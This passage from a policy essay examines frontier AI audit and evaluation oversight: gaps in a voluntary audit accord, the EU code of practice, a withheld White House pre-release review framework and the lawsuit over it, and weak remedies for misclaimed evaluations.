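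Desai mainly criticizes the accord for not defining who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and an evaluator might assess controls it helped design. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent review of the assessors' work.

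Desai's firm sells such assessments, and strict qualifications could keep cheaper competitors out. But the definitions are missing regardless of her commercial interest, and she concedes that assurance firms like hers don't automatically have the technical skills to assess every part of an AI system. A second auditor, with a similar interest, argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects careful auditors from rivals who undercut them. The numbers in the earlier example of a $13,000 audit support that argument, since low fees remove an auditor's reason to protect its reputation.

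There is a reasonable case for starting with a voluntary agreement. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was a start and not "the only thing we will ever do". Congress is deadlocked on AI legislation, so the alternative in September was probably no federal commitment. Nobody yet knows what the best frontier audit looks like, and a hurried definition might have excluded METR by requiring an accounting licence, or excluded people who know how to examine a company's records by requiring experience of testing models. Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia told CEPA that rigid regimes struggle to keep up with the technology, and the EU's postponed deadlines give his view some support.

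Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects this approach. He told NPR that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks. His objection is strongest where a company has something to hide, because the company can choose a lenient auditor and still keep its promise.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific than this agreement. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed its safety chapter in 2025, but Meta refused. The signatories agreed to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that pose the most serious risks. A company can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could become a loophole, although it does require companies to search.

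The accord has some legal significance. If a company falsely announced that an independent auditor had confirmed its controls, the FTC could treat the announcement as deceptive, as it has done with other broken promises to customers. But the timetable agreed in December sets no date for publishing the auditor's name, the scope of the work or the findings, so outsiders may struggle to tell whether such an announcement is true.

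### A government test that nobody can read

In a separate programme, the US government reviews frontier models, and companies may give it access to a model for up to 30 days before release. On 2 June 2026, Trump ordered officials to write a framework for these reviews within 60 days, and a White House official told Semafor that it was finished on time. The administration discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and others on 4 August but said it had no plans to publish the document (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

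The public therefore doesn't know which models the framework covers, what its thresholds are or which "trusted partners" get early access to the models. The process for deciding which models to cover may itself be classified, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Test results may also be hard to find. A letter released in June by the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that the government had told its testing centre, CAISI, to stop publishing findings on frontier models.

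Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents on 1 September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government first released 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. On 30 October the government withheld all of a further 30 records, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and 28 messages to AI companies about which partners could have early access. Its letter, summarised in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), cited national security, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of its internal and legal discussions. No court appears to have ruled on these grounds.

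Some secrecy makes sense. If the framework includes tests of a model's ability to attack computer systems, publishing the questions could help attackers and let developers train models to pass. The coalition of 28 groups that wrote to Trump in September ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the Center for American Progress. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), they asked for the framework's standards, requirements and structure, but accepted that the government could withhold sensitive parts. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller ones.

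Suppose a developer announces that its model "passed the White House review". An outsider can't tell whether the review has a pass mark. Trump's order says the framework is not a licensing or approval requirement, so calling the model "government-approved" would go further than the order does. The most the developer could safely claim may be that it submitted the model and the government raised no objection.

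Even if the review has a pass mark, its value depends on how many unsafe models would pass. Suppose half of all models are safe and every safe one passes. If the review lets through one unsafe model in ten, a model that passed has a 91% chance of being safe. If it lets through nine in ten, the chance is 53%, barely above the 50% before the review. No public evidence shows which rate is closer to the real one.

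Someone who suspects that the developer never took part will find it just as hard to check. A company could refuse to show its correspondence on the grounds that the process is confidential, which would sound plausible even if no correspondence existed. The impersonation rule forbids false claims of government endorsement, but only officials have the records that would expose one, and they would have to choose to act. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) also raises the worry that the administration may favour some companies over others for political reasons. There is no public evidence that it has done so in these reviews. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell an earned pass from a political favour, which also hurts developers that earned theirs.

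### Registers, scope and evaluators' names

There appears to be no public register of frontier AI audits. The STAR Registry lists AIUC-1 certificates for agents, and METR lists its own reports. The EU is due to have a public database of high-risk systems, including details of any notified body's certificate, but it won't list frontier models themselves. A buyer who wants to know who has examined a frontier model has to search the developer's documents and each evaluator's website. This search won't reveal an audit that went badly if the contract kept it private.

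No American law described here makes a developer publish the full scope of an outside audit. SB 53 comes closest by requiring large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risk. A developer can write this disclosure in its own words and leave out the evaluator's list of what wasn't tested. It may also remove trade secrets and material that could endanger security if published, but it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why.

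No specific penalty exists for misusing an AI evaluator's name. An evaluator can sue under trademark law or try to persuade the FTC to bring a case under its impersonation rule, which the evaluator can't enforce itself. Both remedies work best against a company that uses an evaluator's logo to claim a test that never happened. They are less certain to work against a company that hired the evaluator but quotes only the favourable half of a sentence. The FTC could call such a quotation deceptive under its general powers, but a first offence would usually lead to an order like Workado's, with no fine.
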